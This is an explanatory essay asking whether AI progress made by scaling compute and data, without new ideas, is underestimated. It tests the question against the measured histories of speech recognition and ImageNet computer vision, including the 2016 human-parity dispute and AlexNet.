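# Why AI progress made without conceptual breakthroughs is often misjudged

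## What is progress without a conceptual breakthrough?

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) by training systems with more computing power and data, by tuning methods that already work, and occasionally by replacing a method with a different one. Much recent progress has not depended on any new idea that an outsider could name. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, says, "The story is dominated by scale." According to its November 2026 update, the computing power used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

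Some people who follow the field suspect that observers misjudge progress made without a conceptual breakthrough. They think an advance that nobody can credit to a clever idea looks like more of the same, so people expect too little of it or give it too little weight. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and it treats several different mistakes as one. Checking it requires defining some terms.

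### Scale, refinement and conceptual breakthrough

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the system does well on its training data. A language model trains on text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

Scale means the amount of computing power, data and parameters that go into a system. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a clear example of progress through scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 kept the architecture of its predecessor, GPT-2, apart from one change to the pattern in which words in a passage connect to each other. The number of parameters grew from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. The paper describes the approach as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data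 and the length of training.

A refinement is a small improvement to an existing method, such as the filtering of GPT-3's training data. Much of that data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the raw text was poor. GPT-3's developers kept the pages that most resembled good reference texts and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Filtering out bad pages involves no new theory of language, but it helps because a model learns more from cleaner text.

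A conceptual breakthrough is a new principle or method that changes how people approach a problem. Machine translation had one around 1990. Until then, most programmers wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. Researchers at IBM instead gave a computer a large collection of human-translated sentences and had it work out which words tend to correspond. Today's systems share almost no details with IBM's, but they still learn to translate from examples.

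### How researchers measure progress

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which Our World in Data explains as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives a rule of thumb for the common type of language model: training compute is six times the product of the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the number of passes through the data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

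Such figures are rough. An analyst can also start from the hardware and multiply the speed of the chips by the hours they ran, and the two methods may give answers that differ by a factor of about three. That difference matters little when the quantity being studied has grown by a factor of millions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare systems. The WMT 2014 benchmark, for instance, consists of sentences to translate between English and other languages, and the usual score (BLEU) measures how closely a system's output matches a human translation. A benchmark is called saturated once the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes better systems from worse ones.

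Benchmarks measure tasks that people care about, more or less. Researchers who study scale often prefer a plainer quantity, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to compute, data or model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

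Here C is the compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss can't get below with any amount of compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls, and it is small for language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted a version without the floor and got an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The paper also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered if the number of parameters stayed the same. Changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. GPT-3 then extended the curve by another two orders of magnitude and departed from it only slightly.

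Methods improve as well, and the usual way to express this is to ask how much compute they save. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name misleads a little. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in the essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), points out that much of the saving may come from better data, and counts data filtering as part of it. Effective compute puts scale and efficiency into a single number:

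effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those of a reference year. The model's effective compute is then 2 × 10²⁴ × 5 = 10²⁵ FLOP, which is how much the developer would have needed to train an equally good model with the old methods.

The formula is convenient because it measures chips and methods in a common unit. Five times as many chips and a method five times as efficient count as the same amount of progress, whatever anyone thinks of the idea behind the method. But *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that itself relies on effective compute, acknowledges that the measure does not distinguish reducing the compute needed for an existing ability from making a new one possible. For example, distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large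 one, can reproduce most of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute, but, as Ho notes, it does not give the developer with the largest model a better one.

### Why the borders are disputed

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is the obvious candidate for a conceptual breakthrough in recent AI. It also shows how hard it is to distinguish a breakthrough from other kinds of progress.

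*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer in pursuit of an old goal, better machine translation. The leading systems were then recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Each step has to wait for the one before it, which leaves much of a chip's capacity for parallel calculation unused. The transformer replaces the running summary with attention, an operation in which each layer compares every word directly with every other word and works out how much each should count in interpreting the rest. During training, these comparisons can all run at the same time. On the WMT 2014 English-to-German translation test, the transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, about two points above the best earlier result, after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

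"Attention Is All You Need" presented a new translation model that relied on attention alone, but most of the model's parts already existed. Other researchers had used attention alongside recurrent networks, and the paper credits earlier work for several of the techniques that make deep networks trainable. The reviewers at NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, disagreed about how to describe its novelty. One wrote that none of the techniques were "strikingly novel in themselves", though getting the combination to work was "a major achievement". Another called the architecture "entirely novel". Both descriptions are fair, since the first reviewer was looking at the components and the second at the whole.

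Years of scaling followed. Training the larger of the two 2017 models took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the paper's estimate. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists in its summary of findings, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly twenty million times as much. How much of what today's models can do should be credited to the 2017 idea, and how much to chips and money?

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of some 230 models, estimated that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. It added that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it worthwhile to use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it did. Its experiments compared how much compute small transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, needed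 to reach the same loss. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. An innovation whose efficiency gain grows with compute is called scale-dependent. The models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the advantage at the frontier is an extrapolation.

If that pattern holds, part of the credit cannot be divided between the idea and the compute, because the gain at large scale required both. Ideas that depend on scale are also easy to misjudge early on. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several methods that are supposed to help when more compute is used, and found that they made small models worse but matched the baseline as the models grew. A researcher who tried them only on a small model would have had good reason to drop them.

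Other cases are just as hard to classify. Gundlach and colleagues also count a 2022 correction to the ratio of training data to parameters as scale-dependent, because its benefit grows with model size, though it needs no new mechanism and sounds like a refinement. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, still use the transformer architecture, but an August 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page found them as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. They may therefore count as a large breakthrough if judged by what they can newly do, but not if judged by their architecture.

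Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that when gains depend on scale, the same series of models can display rapid algorithmic progress against one reference method and none against another. Any estimate of the share of progress that came from new ideas therefore depends on how advances are classified and which baseline is used, and a conclusion is weak if reclassifying the transformer reverses it. The difficulty is smaller for questions about perception, because what matters is whether observers thought they were looking at a new idea, and researchers can ask them.

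### Three claims inside "misjudged"

To say that people misperceive progress without breakthroughs could mean any of the following:

- They underestimate its rate. Systems improve faster than people expect.
- They grant it less importance than they would grant equal progress from a new idea.
- Its results surprise them. They do not foresee what the improved systems can do.

The rate claim is the easiest to test. The test requires predictions written down in advance, with a number and a date, and a record of what happened. The claim gains support if forecasts of AI performance repeatedly fall short across different forecasters and benchmarks, and it fails if the errors scatter evenly on both sides. But a forecaster who is too pessimistic about AI in general will also be too pessimistic about progress from scale. To show that the missing breakthrough causes the error, one would have to find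 larger underestimates where progress came from scale and refinement than where it came from new ideas. A fair number of scored forecasts exist, but few are sorted by the source of the progress.

People can be right about how fast models improve and still not foresee what the models will be able to do. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop about GPT-3. One participant said the steady growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Yet participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. The ability that drew the most attention was learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

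Recollections of surprise are weak evidence, since nobody recorded what the participants had expected. A proper test would be to ask people beforehand how likely a larger model is to succeed at each task on a specific list. It would confirm the surprise claim if the models succeeded at far more tasks than the probabilities implied, and refute it if the probabilities matched the outcomes. The list would have to include tasks that the model turns out to fail, because GPT-3 also struggled with some kinds of reading comprehension and inference.

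A dispute from 2020 shows how the claims get mixed up in practice. LAMBADA is a benchmark in which a system predicts the last word of a passage, chosen so that the whole passage is needed to guess it. A group of language researchers led by Yonatan Bisk observed that doubling the size of the best model had added only 1.5 percentage points, and concluded that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3, about ten times larger than the previous record holder, then raised the score from 68 to 76 percent, and to 86 percent with a few worked examples in the prompt.

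The critics seem to have underestimated the effect of scale only slightly. GPT-3 was ten times larger, or a little over three doublings, so their own figure of 1.5 points per doubling would have put it at about 73 percent, not far below the 76 it got without examples. The bigger miss was failing to foresee the effect of the examples, which lowered the score of the smallest model in the series by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. But the critics' main point was a judgement about what the progress was worth. They held that understanding language takes experience of the physical and social world, so higher scores from more text would not lead there.

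The importance claim is that people judge an advance to be worth less because it lacks a new idea. This sets it apart from the claims about underestimated rates and surprising results, which could both follow from a general failure to keep up with a fast-moving field. The cleanest test would be an experiment in which two groups read about the same improvement on the same benchmark. One group would be told that it came from a new method, and the other that it came from ten times the compute. Both would then rate how much the improvement matters and how far it changes what they expect next. Lower ratings from the compute group would confirm the importance claim, and equal ratings would count against it.

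Even if people do discount progress made without a conceptual breakthrough, they may be right to. How an advance came about can help predict what follows, because a new method may lead to further gains or be cheap to copy, while adding compute costs more money each time. The discount could be called an error only if advances from scale were shown to have led to as much later progress, or had as much effect, as the advances people rated more highly. Cases of equal progress are also hard to find outside an experiment, since effective compute equates a new method with a larger compute budget only at a given scale. The claim about importance is therefore the hardest of the three to test. Most of the available evidence concerns only the rate of progress, because a scored forecast records what someone expected and when, but seldom what they thought would cause it or how much it would matter.

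## What drove the gains in speech recognition?

Speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into text, has one of the longest records of measured performance of any AI task. Several researchers wrote down their predictions along the way, so their judgements can be checked against the results without relying on hindsight.

The usual score is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the system substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I). The total is then divided by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

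word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "please send the final report to her office by noon" and the system returns "please send a final report to office by at noon". The output has "a" in place of "the", lacks "her" and contains an extra "at". That makes three errors in ten spoken words, an error rate of 30 percent. Confusing "a" with "the" counts as much as dropping a "not". Researchers often give improvements in relative terms, describing a fall from 20 to 15 percent as a 25 percent reduction rather than one of 5 percentage points.

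### Pierce's case against the field

In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?". He estimated that existing systems were about 95 percent accurate for small vocabularies and few speakers, and he saw no economic use for such systems.

Furui (2015), in a Japanese essay also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce's argument. People take in little of what others say from the sound alone and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. General speech recognition would therefore need the intelligence and language knowledge of a native speaker, which no machine had. Pierce also thought the work was poor science, because researchers kept trying things without establishing anything basic or certain. Bell Labs stopped its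 research on speech recognition, and Itakura, on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it some years later.

### Counting words instead of writing grammars

IBM had shown a recogniser for single spoken digits in 1964, but its Research Division started a group for continuous speech only in 1972. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company started the group because it feared customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group that summer.

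The group treated recognition as a problem of decoding a noisy signal. Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible string of words. The system should pick the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' rule,

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate W, so the system only has to find the W with the largest P(A|W) × P(W). The acoustic model gives P(A|W), the probability that these words would produce this sound, and the language model gives P(W), the probability that anyone would say these words. "Their" and "there" sound alike, so the choice between them depends on the language model.

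IBM's acoustic model was a hidden Markov model. The group first converted each hundredth of a second of the recording into one of 200 symbols, each standing for a typical sound. A hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of states, which correspond roughly to parts of its speech sounds. At each time step, the model either stays in its current state or moves on, with fixed probabilities, and produces a symbol. The same chain can represent slow and fast speech because a state can last for any number of steps. If a state has a 0.7 chance of lasting another step, it lasts exactly three steps with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.15. The states are "hidden" because only the symbols are observable, so P(A|W) is the probability of producing those symbols, summed over all the paths through the chain.

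An algorithm called expectation-maximization learns these probabilities from transcribed recordings, so nobody has to set them by hand. It starts from a guess, works out which states probably produced which parts of the recordings, adjusts the probabilities to fit, and repeats. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) call the algorithm's introduction the biggest single advance in the field in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*.

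The language model was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. IBM used trigrams, or sequences of three words. If "price of" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "price of oil" occurs 30 times, the estimated probability of "oil" after "price of" is 30/200, or 0.15. But many ordinary phrases never occur in the collection, and a probability of zero would make them impossible to recognise. The group therefore mixed three estimates:

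P(w₃|w₁,w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Each f is a frequency in the text, and the weights λ add up to one. A word that never follows "price of" still gets a small probability from how often it follows "of" and how often it occurs overall.

Pierce was right that listeners depend on expectation, and P(W) is a crude version of it. But he missed in his letter that word counts can supply a useful part of that expectation without any understanding.

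Counting also had practical advantages over grammar rules. Rules only mark sentences as allowed or forbidden, while a recogniser has to pick the likeliest of several allowed sentences, and more text improves the counts without more work by linguists. Yet the group didn't expect trigrams to last. Jelinek writes that they were "sure" a grammatical approach would be better. An earlier attempt to strengthen the language model with parts of speech had failed, but in 1987 they paid for a large collection of sentences with hand-marked grammatical structure so they could build a grammatical model. Their spending on the alternative is fairly good evidence that even the people who gained most from a crude method underrated it.

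The early gains from the statistical approach are harder to measure. In 1971 the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) began a project that relied mostly on templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek, who was hardly neutral, judges that its best system was Dragon, the one built on hidden Markov models. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later used this contest as an example of computation beating built-in human knowledge. But IBM and the ARPA teams worked on different tasks, so comparing their error rates would not measure the difference between the approaches.

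The switch from rules to statistics is still the clearest conceptual breakthrough in speech recognition, because it changed what researchers thought they had to supply. Much of what followed was refinement, such as the triphone, which models a speech sound together with its two neighbours. About 50 sounds give 50³, or 125,000, possible triphones, so researchers used decision trees to merge similar ones.

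### The evaluations of the 1990s

DARPA and NIST, the US standards institute, later organised tests with the same recordings and scoring for everyone. The tasks grew harder, moving from commands with a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar to newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations. The chart *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* plots the results from 1988 to 2003 separately for each task.

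Error rates on a single task could fall quickly. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2 percent in 1997 to 13.5 percent in 1998. That is a relative reduction of about 17 percent, though part of it could come from a different set of recordings. Hidden Markov models remained the standard method throughout, so the likely causes are refinement, data and faster computers. But each harder task brought the error rate back up, and anyone who asked only whether computers could transcribe speech would have been told "not yet" for two decades.

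*A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), published by Bell Labs after it had returned to the field, describes real progress over thirty years but says that understanding at human level "still eludes us". Levinson, in *Speech Recognition Technology*, reports that both main speakers and many participants at a 1993 US National Academy of Sciences colloquium supported three propositions: the best experimental systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, systems that reached human level would strongly resemble the existing ones, and the technology was already commercially viable.

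Levinson rejected the first two. Ptolemaic astronomers could predict the positions of planets more and more accurately by adding circles upon circles, without learning what moved the planets. Levinson argued that speech researchers were likewise improving transcription while ignoring meaning, and borrowed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that climbing a tree looks like a first step towards the moon. Levinson forecast that improvements would come "painfully slowly" and that human-level recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, after a true change of paradigm.

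Levinson discounted progress explicitly because it lacked a new idea. He admitted that this was a minority view, and most of the specialists in the room seem to have expected the opposite. The episode is therefore evidence against any simple claim that experts dismiss incremental gains.

Others were more concerned with reliability. In *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, Price (1998) saw "remarkable progress" over ten years, but wrote that even minor noise or a change of vocabulary severely reduced accuracy.

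Error rates stayed high longest on telephone conversations. In 2011, a well-trained conventional system that processed each recording once, without adapting to the speaker, still had an error rate of 27.4 percent on a set of calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation. Progress may have appeared to stall partly for lack of measurement, since researchers at IBM noted in 2017 that the test sets from 2002 to 2004 had gone unused for more than a decade.

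### Neural networks in 2011 and 2012

The 27.4 percent error rate comes from a comparison by Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. They kept the hidden Markov models but changed the component that scores how well a slice of sound fits each state. They replaced its mixtures of bell curves with a deep neural network, meaning one with several layers between input and output. The error rate fell to 18.5 percent, a relative reduction of about a third. This was a year before a deep network won the ImageNet contest in computer vision.

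Hinton and colleagues explain that researchers had used neural networks for speech recognition with some success two decades earlier, but only with a single intermediate layer, because neither the hardware nor the training methods could handle many layers and large amounts of data. The benefit was too small for them to replace the standard method. Someone who dismissed neural networks in 1995 was reading the available results correctly, but those results didn't show how well the same idea would work at a larger scale.

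There was also a new idea, pre-training. Before the network learned to identify speech sounds, each layer in turn learned the statistical patterns in its input without labels. Ordinary training then adjusted the whole network. Pre-training gave the many layers a sensible starting point and made the network less likely to memorise the training examples.

By 2013, pre-training looked less important than it had two years earlier. In that year's overview, *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury agree that pre-training triggered the breakthrough, but report that it is unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled data. Random starting values work if their size is right. They credit better learning procedures, more computing power, more data and better software engineering. The first recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses", and it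 had only slightly outperformed the best rival on a small test.

The 2011 drop in error rates can be credited to a new idea, since that idea led researchers to try an old method again. But it seems more accurate to credit the drop mostly to applying more compute and data to the old method, because those turned out to be what it needed. No one could have known this in 2011.

### The dispute over human parity

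In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone conversations as well as professionals did. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports results on a two-part NIST test set from 2000. Switchboard contains conversations between strangers on an assigned topic, and CallHome contains calls between friends and relatives. To measure human performance, Microsoft added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service without comment. One person transcribed each segment and another checked it. Their error rate was 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.8 and 11.0 percent for the system.

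The published results allow a rough breakdown of the system's last few points. This table follows one type of acoustic network and then adds the others:

| System | What changed | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 300 hours of speech, n-gram language model | starting point | 10.0% | 19.2% |
| Same, with 2,000 hours of speech | data | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Same, with neural language models added | new component | 6.6% | 12.5% |
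| Several such systems combined | refinement and compute | 5.8% | 11.0% |

More data gave the largest gain on CallHome, and the neural language models gave the largest on Switchboard. The size of each gain depends somewhat on the order in which the improvements are added. With the neural language models already added, the extra speech lowers the Switchboard error by 1.1 points instead of 1.4. The table also understates the role of compute, because training on 2,000 hours of speech would have taken months if Microsoft had not spread the work over many processors. Xiong and colleagues credit "careful engineering and optimization" of networks whose basic structures had long been familiar.

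IBM disputed the claim of human parity within months. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported a better system, with error rates of 5.5 percent on Switchboard and 10.3 percent on CallHome, but still denied that it matched human transcribers. They asked three experienced transcribers to work carefully and a fourth to check their work. The best transcriber's error rates were 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. Saon and colleagues also pointed out that the training data included the voices of 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers. The system's error rate averaged about 8 percent across all six of IBM's test sets.

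In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) responded to the concern that Microsoft's system had an advantage because it had heard some of the test speakers in training. The system made more errors on the four speakers it had not heard before (7.5 percent against 5.9), but human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap (7.7 against 6.0). Those four people were probably harder to understand. In an informal test at a conference, visitors compared a human and a machine transcript of the same sentence and correctly identified the human one in 53 percent of 353 trials, about the rate expected from guessing. Stolcke and Droppo also noted that human accuracy is not fixed, since using more transcribers, or letting them discuss disagreements, would lower the error rate further.

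The reply answers the objection about the overlap of speakers well. It is less convincing on CallHome, where IBM's transcribers made a third fewer errors than the best machine, although hearing the whole conversation may have helped them. Microsoft had matched routine commercial transcription on one kind of phone call, but careful experts still made fewer errors. The lowest Switchboard error rate on the benchmark tracker Wizwand is now 4.3 percent, which is also below the rate for IBM's transcribers.

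On transcription, the majority's 1993 prediction was closer than Levinson's. Microsoft's system still contained hidden Markov states and used an n-gram model for its first pass, and it did nothing to make meaning central. Neural networks were, however, a larger change than "strongly reminiscent" suggests. Levinson's standard was ordinary conversation with a machine under ordinary conditions, and a Switchboard score can't establish whether a system meets it.

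### More hours of speech, and the speakers left out

Robert Mercer, who joined Jelinek's group in 1972, is credited with the slogan "there is no data like more data". OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, applied this idea on a much larger scale. Its training set held 680,000 hours of speech, 340 times as much as Microsoft's, according to Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues in *Connecting the Dots*. Whisper used an ordinary transformer, so its gains can be attributed to scale more clearly than those of any earlier system. The developers of two later systems, built for other purposes, acknowledged that Whisper still outperformed their systems on some standard benchmarks.

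By then LibriSpeech, one of the main benchmarks, had little room left for improvement. It consists of audiobook recordings, divided into a clean set and a harder, noisier one. *wer are we*, a public list of records, gives human error rates of 5.83 percent on the clean set and 12.69 percent on the noisier one, compared with 1.8 and 2.9 percent for a 2021 model. In April 2026 Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* listed both sets as effectively saturated.

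Scores like these are a poor guide to how well a system handles a bad phone line. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, describes a 2020 study that tested three commercial systems on 50 real customer service calls. The systems had error rates of 16.5 to 19.2 percent on the calls, compared with 10.2 to 11.6 percent on Switchboard. Even the Switchboard error rates were nearly double the rate Microsoft's research system had achieved four years earlier.

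The gap between accents is larger, and scale has not reliably closed it. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. Error rates on mainstream US English were often close to zero. The average gap between a standard accent and the worst-recognized one ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and for some accents a newer system's error rate was as much as 65 points higher than an older one's.

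The comparison mixes systems with different aims, so it can't isolate the effect of training data. But it gives a reason to discount some gains from scale, and that reason has nothing to do with the lack of a new idea. Developers test each new system mainly on speech that earlier systems already handled well. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in these systems' technical reports took any account of accents.

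## What drove the gains in computer vision?

Computer vision, the automatic interpretation of images, also has a shared benchmark with a long record of results. Vision researchers have separated the causes of progress more thoroughly than speech researchers have, because several of them retrained years-old networks with newer methods. Their experiments show how much of a gain came from a network's design and how much from its training.

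### The ImageNet results

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowd workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Each photograph has one official label even if it shows several objects, so the rules allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error rate is the share of test images whose label matches none of the five guesses.

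The results up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the 2015 result comes from the textbook.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
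| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and cut the error rate by 9.4 percentage points, the largest drop of any winner. The winners in 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet had, but neither year is as famous as 2012.

The organisers also had two people take the test. The better one, who had practised on similar images, had an error rate of 5.1 percent, and the other 12.0 percent. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a machine error rate of 4.94 percent, the first published machine result below 5.1 percent, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. People made mistakes largely because they confused similar categories, such as the 120 breeds of dog, or did not know that a category existed. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25 percent, and the organisers retired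 the classification contest.

### What was new in AlexNet?

Before 2012 the best systems worked in two stages. Programmers wrote procedures that summarised the edges and textures in each part of an image, and a fairly simple classifier then learned to sort the summaries into categories. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, learned both stages from raw pixels. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and measures how well each position matches a pattern. The network learns these patterns during training, and its later layers combine the patterns that earlier layers detect.

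Most of AlexNet's components were old. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) dates convolutional networks trained by backpropagation to the 1980s. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Hinton and others popularised it in that decade, but according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, they were not the first to discover the basic idea. Rectified linear units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, also already existed. The newest component was dropout, which Hinton's group had only recently developed. It switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

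Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, made it practical to train a network with 60 million parameters. Other contestants had GPUs too. The University of Amsterdam team that won the 2011 contest for locating objects trained its classifier on one, but used it to speed up a method based on hand-designed features. The labelled photographs mattered because a network of AlexNet's size can memorise a small training set. When the Toronto team added more ImageNet photographs to the training data, the error rate fell from 16.4 to 15.3 percent.

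AlexNet's reputation comes partly from how far ahead of the other entries it finished in 2012. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner's, so the older approach seemed to have stalled. A year later, the vast majority of entries were deep convolutional networks, and 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined.

Most vision researchers had not expected this. AlexNet's developers later recalled that reviewers for the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The developers had an interest in telling this story, but if it is true, the reviewers discounted a result because it lacked ideas.

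AlexNet fits the definition of a conceptual breakthrough in one respect, because it led researchers to stop designing features by hand. Technically, it was mostly an old method with more data, more compute and a few refinements, much like the speech networks of 2011. People celebrated this gain from scale, which complicates the suspicion that they dismiss such gains. But they remember it as a breakthrough, perhaps because the improvement was so large and sudden.

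### How much compute better methods saved

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less training compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet. Their target was the accuracy of their own AlexNet replication, which had the correct label among its five guesses for 79.1 percent of images. They calculated each later network's training compute by multiplying the arithmetic operations per image by the number of training images and the number of epochs (passes through those images) needed to reach the target.

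AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. The number of images is the same for both and cancels out:

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

A 44-fold saving is about 5.5 halvings (log₂ 44). Over seven years, that is one halving every 15 months or a little more, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. They found a similar halving time, 17 months, when they set the target at the accuracy of the later ResNet-50. Moore's law, the historical trend in the cost of computer chips, would have given an 11-fold saving over the same seven years. Ajeya Cotra later used Hernandez and Brown's estimate in a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive.

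GoogLeNet had cut the compute 4.3-fold by 2014, and networks designed for mobile phones later raised the saving to 11-fold and then 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown credit several techniques, including sparser connections, automated search for good designs, and batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range during training. They didn't measure how much each technique contributed, and they relied partly on the inventors' own accounts, though they noted that inventors have a reason to emphasise novelty.

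Some of the saving also came from how the comparison was run. The later networks trained for the comparison used a smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. This change alone often improved the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The saving also depends on the baseline. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold.

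But the 44-fold figure may greatly underestimate total algorithmic progress in the period, because it starts from AlexNet and so excludes the gain from AlexNet itself. Matching AlexNet by scaling up a system based on hand-designed features might have taken an enormous amount of compute, if it was possible at all.

Hernandez and Brown add that most researchers they talked to found the figure of 44 surprisingly high. This suggests that specialists underestimate the rate of progress from accumulated improvements, but reports of surprise are usually weak evidence, and some of the improvements, such as batch normalisation, arguably count as new ideas.

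Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided choosing a single target. They collected the published results of 124 vision models and fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy, which counts only a system's first guess:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a model short of either compute or images scores badly, even if it has plenty of the other. The year is a proxy for better methods.

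The coefficients give the rate of algorithmic progress. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × log 2, or about 0.107, to C, while a year of improvement in methods adds 0.159. Better methods therefore have the same effect as doubling the compute every 0.107 / 0.159 years, or about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula many times to random samples of their data, the average was nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

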